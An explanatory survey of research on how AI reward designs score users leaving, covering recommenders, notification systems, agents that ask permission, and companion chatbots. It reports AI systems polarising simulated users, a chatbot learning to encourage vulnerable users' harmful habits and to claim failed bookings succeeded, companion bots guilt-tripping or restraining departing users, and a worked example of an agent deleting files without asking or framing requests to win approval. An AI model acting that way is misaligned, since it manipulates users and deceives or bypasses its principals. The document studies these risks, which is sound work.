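A system can reduce one kind of exit while increasing another. Suppose one ranking leads a user to view 20 items in an evening, click and save two of them, and return after a day. Another leads the user to view 60 items, make the same two saves, and return after two days. The table scores both evenings without discounting, using β = 1 and 15 seconds per item.

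| Quantity scored | 20 items, back after 1 day | 60 items, back after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| FeedRec's full reward | 2.105 | 2.303 |
| RLUR's watch time (seconds) | 300 | 900 |
| RLUR's absence (days, lower is better) | 1 | 2 |
| Pinterest's later saves | 2 | 2 |

FeedRec's reward and RLUR's watch time favour the long evening session, while the penalty for absence favours the short one. Pinterest's reward does not distinguish between them. A penalty for ending a session trains a system to prolong it. A penalty for absence allows a session to end early if the user soon returns. The user may return because the recommendations were good, or because the system recommended a serial whose episodes always break off before the end.

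In Pinterest's data, Wang and colleagues found that users returned sooner after longer sessions, which could lead designers to treat longer sessions and sooner returns as one goal. When sessions were split at five minutes, the median difference in return time was about 2.2 hours. As they point out, this is only a correlation. People who like the site may both stay longer and return sooner, and if so, artificially lengthening their sessions would not bring them back sooner.

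One of their experiments suggests that the goals can diverge. The first version of the penalty for abandoned close-ups used the same one-second limit for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period, retention and engagement declined among less active users. The trend turned positive only after the company lowered the limit to half a second for this group. A shorter test, or one that measured only home feed sessions, could have missed the problem.

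### How the risk of departure can restrain a system

A cost on leaving can also protect users, as it does when a newsletter's sender can keep readers only by sending less mail. Ben-Porat and colleagues calculate a similar trade-off in their model of departing users. When the system recommends a category of content, the user clicks with probability P, which earns 1 point, and always stays for another recommendation. If the user does not click, they leave permanently with probability Λ. Each recommendation therefore ends the interaction with probability Λ(1 − P), and the expected number of clicks before departure is

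P / (Λ(1 − P)).

Suppose sensational articles have a click probability of 0.5 but drive away half of the users who don't click, while careful articles have a click probability of 0.4 and drive away only a tenth. On average, a user shown sensational articles clicks 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 times before leaving, and a user shown careful ones clicks 0.4 / 0.06 = 6.7 times. A recommender would choose the careful articles if it counted departures, but the sensational ones if it ignored them.

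This model measures success by clicks for both the platform and the user. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) instead models a platform and a user whose interests can conflict. Each piece of content brings the platform some revenue and changes the user's satisfaction, and the most profitable content may be the least satisfying. Satisfaction accumulates over time and determines the probability f that an active user continues to the next step. A user who has left returns with the lower probability (1 − c)·f, where c measures how hard it is to win a user back. The platform maximises discounted revenue and earns nothing while the user is away.

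In one of the paper's examples, a moderately satisfied user continues with probability 0.6 and an enthusiastic one with probability 0.99, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose each visit brings in 1 unit of revenue once satisfaction has settled. If users who have left return as readily as active users continue (c = 0), the moderate user is worth 6.4 units and the enthusiast 9.9, so the platform would sacrifice up to 3.5 units to turn the moderate user into an enthusiast. If users who leave never return (c = 1), the moderate user is worth 2.2 units and the enthusiast 9.2, and the platform would sacrifice up to 7.0.

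Calvano and colleagues prove that, with suitable thresholds between the levels of satisfaction, the user in this example is strictly more satisfied when returning is harder. The platform earns less, but it has more to lose from treating the user badly.

The effect depends on users already being fairly engaged. By the same calculation, raising the probability of continuing from 0.2 to 0.3 is worth 0.9 when users return freely and only 0.15 when they never do. Users with such a low probability of continuing will probably leave soon anyway, so the threat of permanent departure makes investing in them less attractive. The protection is also limited. Calvano and colleagues show that, in a simple version of the model where engagement rises in steps, an optimal policy either brings satisfaction to the threshold of one of the steps and holds it there, or shows the most profitable content throughout.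 Once the user reaches the chosen threshold, the platform gains nothing from making them happier.

It also matters that users in the model find it hard to come back but not to leave, because an obstacle to leaving weakens the platform's reason to treat them well. Suppose an awkward cancellation process raises the probability that a moderately satisfied user stays from 0.6 to 0.9. If users who leave never return, the benefit of making that user enthusiastic falls from 7.0 to 3.9.

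### Satisfied departures and unwanted habits

People also leave because they have got what they came for. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model this cannot happen, since a user who clicks always stays. Suppose instead that a user leaves after a click with probability S, because the article answered their question. The expected number of clicks becomes

P / (Λ(1 − P) + S·P).

With P and Λ both at 0.5, an article that satisfies 80% of those who click gets 0.77 clicks per user. A vaguer article with a click probability of 0.4 gets 1.33 clicks per user even though it satisfies nobody, so penalizing departures now rewards withholding the answer.

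A penalty for absence handles this case better only if the satisfied reader soon has another question. Someone who has finished planning a wedding may have no further use for wedding ideas, and a holiday without a phone looks like dissatisfaction if the software measures only the time between visits. Cai and colleagues correct for some differences between users by using predicted absences, but their method can't show why a particular person stayed away.

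The opposite problem arises when people stay although, on reflection, they would rather leave. Someone who meant to sleep at eleven may still be clicking at one, and the model of departing users counts each click as a success. The threat of departure does not protect these users, because the harm does not make them leave. Calvano and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that optimising for engagement can reduce users' welfare when the two conflict.

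*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies a model in which past viewing builds up an "addictive stock". In economic theories of this kind, past consumption increases the desire for more, so a person can come back sooner while getting less from each visit. RLUR's penalty for absence would fall as the habit grew, and watch time would rise, so the objective would not reflect a problem unless the designer added another signal, such as a survey.

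### Changing the user's preferences

A recommender can also earn more reward by changing what users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this user tampering and test it in a small simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. At each step, the system recommends a political article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns a reward if the user clicks. The five kinds of simulated user range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicks left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click articles from their own side later, up to a probability of 0.75.

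Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each available action. For the left-wing users, the system learned to start with left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked them. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose preferences it could not shift in this way, it recommended what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with simulated users that were not used in training.

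The polarising strategy earned little more than a simple alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then kept to the most successful source. Yet repeated training runs converged on the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, basing it loosely on studies of social media. The result therefore shows that a learning algorithm can exploit such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is among real users.

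One possible remedy, proposed earlier, is to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people's interests also change for their own reasons. A user who has independently become interested in politics would still see very little of it.

Neither this simulation nor the models of departing users show that deployed recommenders learn to block exit. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users cannot leave because every episode lasts exactly 30 recommendations. In the other models, users can leave, and the system can obstruct them only through its choice of content. The rankers at Kuaishou, YouTube and Pinterest also work by selecting and ordering content. Their live tests measured engagement, retention or satisfaction, but not whether users had been trying to stop.

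Allowing the simulated users to leave could make tampering either less or more effective at gaining clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles, each with a click probability of 0.1, would raise the strongly left-wing user's probability of clicking left-wing articles from 0.4 to 0.75. If half of those who don't click an article leave, fewer than 1% of users remain after the eight articles, and the strategy fails. If only a tenth of them leave, 47% remain. By Ben-Porat and colleagues' formula, each remaining user would then click 30 more times on average, which is about 14 clicks for every user who started. Recommending left-wing articles from the beginning would have produced 6.7 clicks per user. When users are slow to leave, a system that counts departures can therefore gain even more from polarising them, because polarised users stay longer.

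## What does a system learn when people refuse or opt out?

When a person switches off an app's notifications, the system that sends them can no longer reach that person, even if they keep using the app. Whether a system learns to avoid this depends partly on how far into the future its objective counts outcomes. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why a system that counts only the response to the current notification would always send one. It earns 1 point if the user opens the notification and 0 otherwise, so it can earn the point only by sending. The score leaves out the possibility that annoyed users will later switch notifications off.

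O'Brien and colleagues instead maximised the discounted number of future notification opens on Twitter. Their model of users had no term for switching notifications off. It assumed that people become more likely to open the next notification after opening several in a row, and less likely after ignoring several. In a 33-day test, the best version had a daily limit two notifications higher than Twitter's existing rules allowed, yet it sent 5.79% fewer notifications. The share that users opened rose by 7.96%. The number of people who kept notifications on rose by 0.09%, which was not statistically significant. Few people change this setting in a month, so even a large test provides little evidence about opt-outs.

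### Putting a price on opting out

The short-video app Douyin, which has over a billion users, counts opt-outs directly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe a system that decides whether to send a notification and when to consider the next one. Its return is the sum, over a period such as a day, of

r⁺ − λ·r⁻

where r⁺ is 1 when the user becomes active, r⁻ records that the user has switched notifications off, and λ is the price of an opt-out.

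In a 14-day test against Douyin's previous system, which planned each user's notifications a day ahead, 1.91% fewer users switched notifications off and the number of active days rose by 0.28%. The new system learned to space notifications out. Gaps of less than 20 minutes became 36% less common, and gaps of three to six hours almost tripled. The share of users who received more than 30 notifications a day fell by 9%, but the share who received none also fell, by 4%, so the system did not simply learn to send less. The test compared two whole systems, and the new one included fixed waiting periods after each notification, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the penalty for opting out.

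That penalty may also be low. During training, λ varies between 0 and 1, so if an opt-out and an active day each score 1, an opt-out subtracts at most as much as one active day adds. Suppose a notification raises the chance that someone opens the app today by 5 percentage points and the chance that they switch notifications off by 1 point. Sending it scores 0.05 − 0.01λ, which is positive for every λ in that range. If an opt-out actually leads to 20 fewer active days later, sending the notification reduces activity by 0.15 days on average. A return that stops at the end of the day omits those later days, so λ would have to be 20 to account for them.

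Other designers penalize messages rather than opt-outs. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn system whose reward combines predicted clicks and actual visits with a penalty that depends on volume. The system increased sessions by 0.72% over an earlier learned policy. Oralytics, an app that encourages dental patients to brush their teeth, also penalizes volume. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which the app decided twice a day whether to prompt each of 79 participants, who took part for 70 days each. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the reward as brushing quality minus a penalty. The penalty applies only when the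 system prompts someone who has had many recent prompts, and part of it applies only if that person is already brushing well.

### When badly fitted messages end the trial

A penalty for dropout has no effect if the learning algorithm doesn't count rewards far enough into the future to include it. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) simulates a 50-day programme that encourages people to walk. Each day the system sends nothing, a general message or one of two messages tailored to different situations, and its reward is the number of extra steps. Every message makes the participant more used to messages, so later ones have less effect. A message that suits the situation lowers the risk of dropout by a tenth, and one that suits it badly raises the risk. When the risk reaches 1, the participant drops out,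 the trial ends and all remaining rewards are 0.

The basic system used Thompson sampling, which here meant picking each action with the probability, given the data so far, that it would produce the most steps that day. The zeros after a dropout lowered the total Karine and Marlin used to judge the system, but not the quantity it was trying to maximise. The system also could not observe whether a participant was able to walk. In one scenario, participants were unable to walk about one day in four, and each message on such a day raised the dropout risk by 0.4. No participant in the basic system's trials reached day 50. When such messages raised the risk by only 0.05, every trial ran to the end.

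Karine and Marlin then let a language model read participants' descriptions of how they felt, such as "I twisted my ankle", and veto messages. The combined system sent fewer messages and collected more reward. The most accurate of three language models, which classified 99.9% of the descriptions correctly, did not produce the highest total reward. The less accurate models mostly erred by vetoing acceptable messages. Karine and Marlin suggest these mistakes may have helped by giving participants a rest from messages, which the basic system had no incentive to do.

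Real programmes have less information about who is about to leave. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a missing response can reflect disengagement rather than a neutral outcome.

### What the system is able to change

Douyin's system can reduce opt-outs only by changing whether and when it sends notifications. The same objective can have a different effect on a system with more options. In the invented example below, each message earns 1 point, and the last two columns give the expected score with no penalty for an opt-out and with a 100-point penalty.

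| Option | Chance of opting out | Opt-out costs 0 | Opt-out costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five messages | 4% | 5 | 1 |
| Two messages | 0.5% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Five messages, with the off switch hidden in a submenu | 1% | 5 | 4 |

If the system controls only the number of messages, penalizing it for opt-outs teaches it to send two instead of five. If it can also hide the opt-out switch, the penalty teaches it to hide the switch, which would gain it nothing if there were no penalty. Raising the penalty does not bring the number of messages back down to two. Hiding the switch remains the best option until the penalty reaches 500, and beyond that the system does best by sending nothing.

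A penalty on notification volume is safer in this respect, because the system can't reduce it by hiding the opt-out switch. The system may still have an incentive to obstruct opt-outs if its objective also counts later clicks and visits, since people who opt out produce fewer of them. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends treating limits on the opt-out rate as hard constraints rather than trading them off against engagement. But if the system can make opting out harder, it can meet such a limit without annoying people any less.

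People already design interfaces that make opting out harder. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), an evaluation of social media settings for teenagers, found that Instagram and Snapchat split notification controls across several screens and switched many categories on by default, so someone who wanted fewer alerts had to opt out repeatedly. If a company let a learning system choose between such layouts and penalized it for opt-outs, the system could learn to choose the ones that make opting out harder. None of the messaging systems described here controlled the opt-out process, so their results do not show whether a deployed system would learn this.

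Systems that control the wording of their messages are already in use. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) reports a two-month randomised trial with 6.4 million users of a tax-filing app. The system chose when to contact each user, through which channel and with what tone, incentive or call to action. Its messages led to 21% fewer unsubscriptions than those from the app's hand-written campaign rules, and the difference was not due to sending fewer messages. Jeunen and Wheeler, who work for the company behind the system, credit better targeting and pacing. But timing, channel and wording varied together, so we can't tell from the trial whether the messages were more useful or more persuasive. The paper describes a reward to the system when users file earlier but no penalty when they unsubscribe, so the fall in unsubscriptions may have been a by-product.

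Giving a system more options can also help the person. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients whose willingness to follow a recommendation falls when the system asks too much and can rise when they succeed. The system has a "motivating action" that earns no reward itself but makes a patient who follows it more willing to accept later treatment. A system that plans ahead will sometimes choose this action over one with an immediate reward. Among the patients each algorithm served worst, the planning algorithm fell short of the best possible policy by only one-third to one-half as much as the next-best algorithm. The simulation can also penalize low engagement, to represent the downside of dropout. The system can't reduce that penalty by making it harder to leave, because it can only recommend treatments, encourage the patient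 or do nothing.

### When an agent asks for permission

A principal can also refuse an action the system proposes. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. Deleting some old files would give it a 0.9 probability of finishing. The principal would approve the deletion with probability 0.8, and a refusal would end the task. Asking first has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while deleting without asking has an expected score of 0.9.

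If q is the probability of approval and s is the probability of success, asking lowers the expected score by (1 − q)·s, so the loss is largest when the principal is most likely to object. With q = 0.8 and s = 0.9, asking is worth 0.72, compared with 0.9 for not asking. A fallback reduces the loss but may not remove it. If the agent could finish half the time without deleting anything, asking would be worth 0.82. The agent's wording can also reduce the loss. If calling the deletion a routine clean-up raised the chance of approval to 0.95, asking would be worth 0.855 even without a fallback.

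A developer could penalise the agent for acting against the principal's wishes. In the original example, if such an act is detected with probability c, the penalty must exceed 0.9/c for asking to score higher. If one act in ten is detected, the penalty must be more than 9 points, which is ten times the expected reward for going ahead. Alternatively, the developer could give the agent a reward of 0.9 for respecting a refusal. That makes the exit value equal to the continuation value, so the agent no longer loses anything by asking. If the reward for respecting a refusal were higher, the agent would gain by making its proposals sound worse than they are.

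An agent has more reason to ask what the principal wants, because the answer may help it finish. If it must choose between two reports to send and guesses correctly 60% of the time, asking a question that raises this to 95% is worthwhile even when only completion is rewarded. Yet *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) observes that agents' ability to ask for missing information remains underdeveloped. It attributes this partly to training data that reward fluent questions rather than ones that reduce uncertainty, and it warns that premature actions may be irreversible.

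Several recent methods therefore reward the questions themselves. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains agents on the quality of their clarifying questions, with no explicit reward for completing tasks, and reports higher task success and shorter dialogues. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) keeps a reward for the final answer and adds 0.3 points for each nat of information a question provides (the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats). Its agent trains with a simulated user who knows the true intent behind each request.

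These methods concern missing information, not consent, and a bonus for information would be a poor way to teach an agent to ask permission. Suppose the agent in the file example received 0.3 points per nat for learning whether the principal approves. If it expects approval with probability 0.95, the answer provides 0.20 nats on average. The bonus is then worth 0.06 points, more than the 0.045 points the agent loses by asking, so it would ask even though approval is almost certain. If it expects approval with probability 0.5, the bonus rises to 0.21 points but the loss rises to 0.45, so it would go ahead without asking even though the principal is as likely as not to refuse.

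In all these examples, a refusal only takes reward away. If the score depends on whether the principal wants the outcome, a refusal can also save the agent from a loss. This happens in the off-switch game, a formal model in which an agent can let a human switch it off.

### People who leave the training data

People who leave also stop supplying examples for the next round of training. This can harm others like them even if the objective gives the system no reason to influence anyone's departure.

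Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that a developer repeatedly retrains to minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over its current users. After each round, the number of users in a group changes from N to

N·ν(R) + b

where R is the group's average loss, ν(R) is the share who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of newcomers. In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and received equally accurate predictions. Small random differences then made one group slightly smaller, and the retrained model favoured the other. After 500 rounds, the smaller group supplied almost none of the data.

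In one of their examples, the model must choose a single number for everyone, but the right number is −1 for one group and +1 for the other. The loss is the squared error, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). The number that minimises the average loss is the average of the right answers across all users, so it is closer to the larger group's answer.

| Larger group's share of users | Average loss | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Share of smaller group who stay |
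|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 24% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 4% |

Hashimoto and colleagues show that the equal split is unstable, so any imbalance eventually grows. The average loss falls by almost two-thirds from the first row to the last, while the smaller group's loss more than triples. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) also notes that overall accuracy can improve because the shrinking group counts for less in the average. The training algorithm does not optimise for driving anyone away, since it treats the current users as fixed in each round. But the developer may mistake the falling average loss for progress. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who give up on a speech recogniser. The problem is then hard to detect,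 because the recogniser receives recordings only from native speakers.

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender whose users have either popular or niche tastes and visit more often after good recommendations and less often after bad ones. If the share of users with popular tastes is above a critical level, the niche users eventually all leave. That critical level changes as people come and go. In one simulation, users with popular tastes made up 50% at first, below the critical level of 53%, and visits from both groups increased. The critical level then fell to 49%, and the niche group declined until it was gone.

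Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They counted listeners as having left after 30 days without an interaction. Close to half of the listeners with mostly niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those with mostly popular tastes. This fits the model, but the two groups may differ in other ways that affect how long they stay. People who leave one service may also find a better one. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) studies several services at once, where each group moves towards the services that serve it better.

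Hashimoto and colleagues propose giving extra weight to the examples with the highest losses, which does not require knowing who belongs to which group. They tested this on text prediction for tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Paid online workers copied out tweets with the help of the software, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate changes in the user population. In the simulation, the extra weight raised the share of African-American English users who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85 and slightly lowered the share of Standard American English users who stayed.

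The method has difficulty distinguishing a badly served minority from faulty or malicious data, since both produce high losses. In the two-group simulation, it kept accuracy for the smaller group at 75% even when that group made up 1% of users. But it needs some members of the group to remain, because it cannot give extra weight to people who no longer appear in the data.

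## How do chat assistants' rewards score the end of a conversation, and what do chatbots do at a goodbye?

Most chat assistants learn partly from ratings of single replies, and each training episode ends with the reply. The score is the same whether the user then leaves or keeps chatting. The exit value E therefore equals the continuation value C, and delaying a goodbye earns the assistant no extra reward.

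The reply to a goodbye still gets a score. If raters prefer a question about tomorrow's plans to a plain farewell, training will favor such questions, and some users will stay to answer them, even though the objective never rewarded keeping users in the conversation.

Exits start to affect the score when a developer trains an assistant on whole conversations, and the size of the effect depends on how the developer combines the ratings of individual replies. Suppose each reply earns about 0.8. If the return is the sum of the ratings, the assistant earns about 4 points less when a user leaves after five replies instead of ten. If the return is the average, leaving early doesn't lower the score. An average can even favor an early exit. If five replies have earned 0.8 each and the next is likely to earn only 0.6, another reply would lower the average to 0.77, so the assistant scores higher if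 the user leaves first.

Developers can also train on what users do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible signals: a thumbs up or down, the mood of the user's next message, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether they come back the next day. A reward for continuing the conversation scores every goodbye as a failure, while a reward for coming back the next day, like the retention objectives of video apps, doesn't penalize a goodbye as long as the user returns.

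### Chai's continuation label

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company trained a reward model on users' behaviour instead of paying people to rate replies. If a conversation contains N replies, the label for reply number i is

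y(i) = 1 if N − i ≥ K, and 0 otherwise,

where K is the number of further messages the user has to send for the reply to count as engaging. With K = 1, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it at all, so the last reply in every conversation is a failure. Someone who got the advice they wanted, said thank you and went to bed produces the same 0 as someone who left in disgust. A conversation of N replies earns N − K points in total, so maximising the sum of the labels means maximising the length of the conversation.

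Chai used the reward model to select replies and did not retrain the chatbot itself on these labels. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the app showed the one the reward model estimated the user was most likely to answer. After a goodbye, all four estimates may be low, because most people who say goodbye then leave, but the app still shows the reply with the highest estimate. If a plain farewell has a 5% chance of drawing another message and a promise to reveal a secret has a 30% chance, the app shows the promise.

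This kind of selection can make a rare reply common. Suppose one in twenty generated farewells contains such a hook and the reward model always ranks it first. Users would then see a hook after 19% of their goodbyes with four candidates (1 − 0.95⁴) and after 56% with sixteen. In live tests, Irvine and colleagues found that sixteen candidates lengthened conversations by about 14% compared with four, but they stayed with four because more candidates cost more and slow the chatbot down.

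The paper reports conversations up to 70% longer and an increase in retention of more than 30%. The retention figure comes from a 30-day test on new users, which compared three reward models with a baseline that had none. The first model predicted whether the user would write again, the second whether the user would keep the reply instead of regenerating it, and the third whether both would happen.

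| Event the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label in the middle row does not count a satisfied goodbye as a failure, because a reply scores 1 if the user doesn't ask to regenerate it, even if the user then says goodnight and leaves. Using this label barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much as using the label that rewards continuing. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the two may be smaller than it looks. Still, these results give a company little reason to assume that the label that leads to the longest conversations also leads to the highest retention.

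Irvine and colleagues did not report what the chatbot wrote when users said goodbye. Their label creates an incentive to prolong conversations, and conversations did become longer, but that may be because the replies were more interesting.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions and added it to two existing rewards, for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on Love reactions, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

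| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Users often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye even when the conversation wasn't ending. With the weight at 0.3, it overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" and answered a user's gibberish with repeated farewells. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the version with the lower weight.

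The farewells probably account for only a small part of the extra hearts. Per 100,000 replies, the version with the higher weight received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" in about 2,080 more replies. If a "bye" raises the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra farewells would add only about two hearts. The rest would have to come from something else, such as the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also observed.

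The reward scored one reply at a time, so the model lost nothing by saying goodbye too early. A "bye" raises the chance of a heart by 0.1 percentage points, which is what an ordinary reply earns on average. If the reward had counted hearts over the whole conversation, an early "bye" would therefore have been a loss whenever it prevented more than one further reply. But this would also make every genuine goodbye a loss, because each missing reply would have had its own small chance of a heart. Han and colleagues suggest instead counting the Love reward only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. They expect this to permit a "bye" when the user wants to finish and discourage it otherwise.

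Meta had chosen Love reactions partly because they predict retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But training on this signal produced a chatbot that tended to end conversations. Both companies wanted users to be happy and to return, but their objectives reward opposite behavior at a goodbye, because Chai's label rewards the user's next message, while Meta's reward was for a reaction that tends to come with the last one. Only Meta's researchers measured how their model behaved at a goodbye.

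### Approval from susceptible users

People differ in how they respond to a plea to stay, and a system trained on their reactions may learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by having a chatbot talk to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the chatbot's replies. They then trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process.

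In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who described temptations such as drug use. Most users approved of sound advice, but some approved of encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users approved of such encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage these users to give in while still giving the others appropriate advice. It recognised these users from hints in their background, such as gullibility or heavy dependence on the chatbot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

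In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Similarly, if a company filtered out open pleading at goodbyes, its chatbot might learn subtler ways to keep people from leaving.

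None of these experiments measured exits. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and the researchers had instructed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse. The experiments do show that a small group of users can teach a model a behaviour that the rest never see. If a few users reward a chatbot for begging them to stay, a test with one typical user could miss the begging.

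### What companion apps reply to a farewell

A chatbot can respond to an exit only if the user announces it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for about 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with the wellness app Flourish, and 12% of those from an earlier study of loneliness. The share rose with conversation length and passed half among some of the longest conversations. The most engaged users are therefore overrepresented among those who say goodbye, and their departure lowers an engagement objective the most.

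The researchers then sent 1,200 farewells to six companion apps, 200 to each. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the authors classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if it did any of the following:

- suggested that the user was leaving too soon
- hinted at something the user would miss
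- implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot
- pressed the user to answer a question
- carried on as if the user had not said goodbye
- described holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm

The share of farewells that drew a manipulative reply was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 37% for the 1,200 farewells, but that is the rate for the other five apps without Flourish (374 of 1,000). With Flourish included, the rate is 31%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some of these replies were as mild as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without meaning to manipulate anyone. About one manipulative reply in eight described physical or coercive restraint.

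### What happens after the reply

In experiments with more than 3,300 US adults, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was slightly different in this experiment.

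| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "One more thing" before you go | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving already? | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Please don't leave, I need you | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. That reply extended the conversation by less than a minute and a half. It worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations, so it did not depend on a relationship having formed.

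The hint made people curious, and the other replies often made them angry enough to write back. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user had sent at least one more message. In 75% of them, the user repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One person comforted the chatbot, and others asked whether it was threatening them. Chai's label with K = 1 would count the chatbot's reply as a success after any of these answers, whether the user wanted to hear more or was trying to get away.

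Scoring replies over a longer period would correct some of this. The reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm gained 1.4 messages over the neutral reply. If a user who keeps the app would send another 500 messages, this gain disappears once the reply makes an extra 0.3% of users quit. The reply greatly increased people's stated intention to quit, which suggests that the real figure could be well above 0.3%, though stated intentions predict behavior poorly. Hinting at one more thing gained 3.4 messages and did not measurably raise the intention to quit. An objective based on long-term retention might therefore teach a chatbot to stop threatening users but keep hinting at one more thing when they try to leave.

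### Reports from users

In the experiments, strangers talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, instead interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, on platforms from Replika to ChatGPT, and 13 of them shared excerpts from their chats. Participants said their companions ended each turn with a follow-up question. One user's companion accepted that he had to leave for school but told him it wanted to hear all about his day that night. A woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

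In the experiments, guilt did not explain why people stayed in the conversation, but De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt after one short chat. Guilt may matter more in a long relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes Replika users who felt "guilt and shame" about deleting or neglecting a companion, and notes that these feelings can get worse when the companion describes itself as hurt or afraid.

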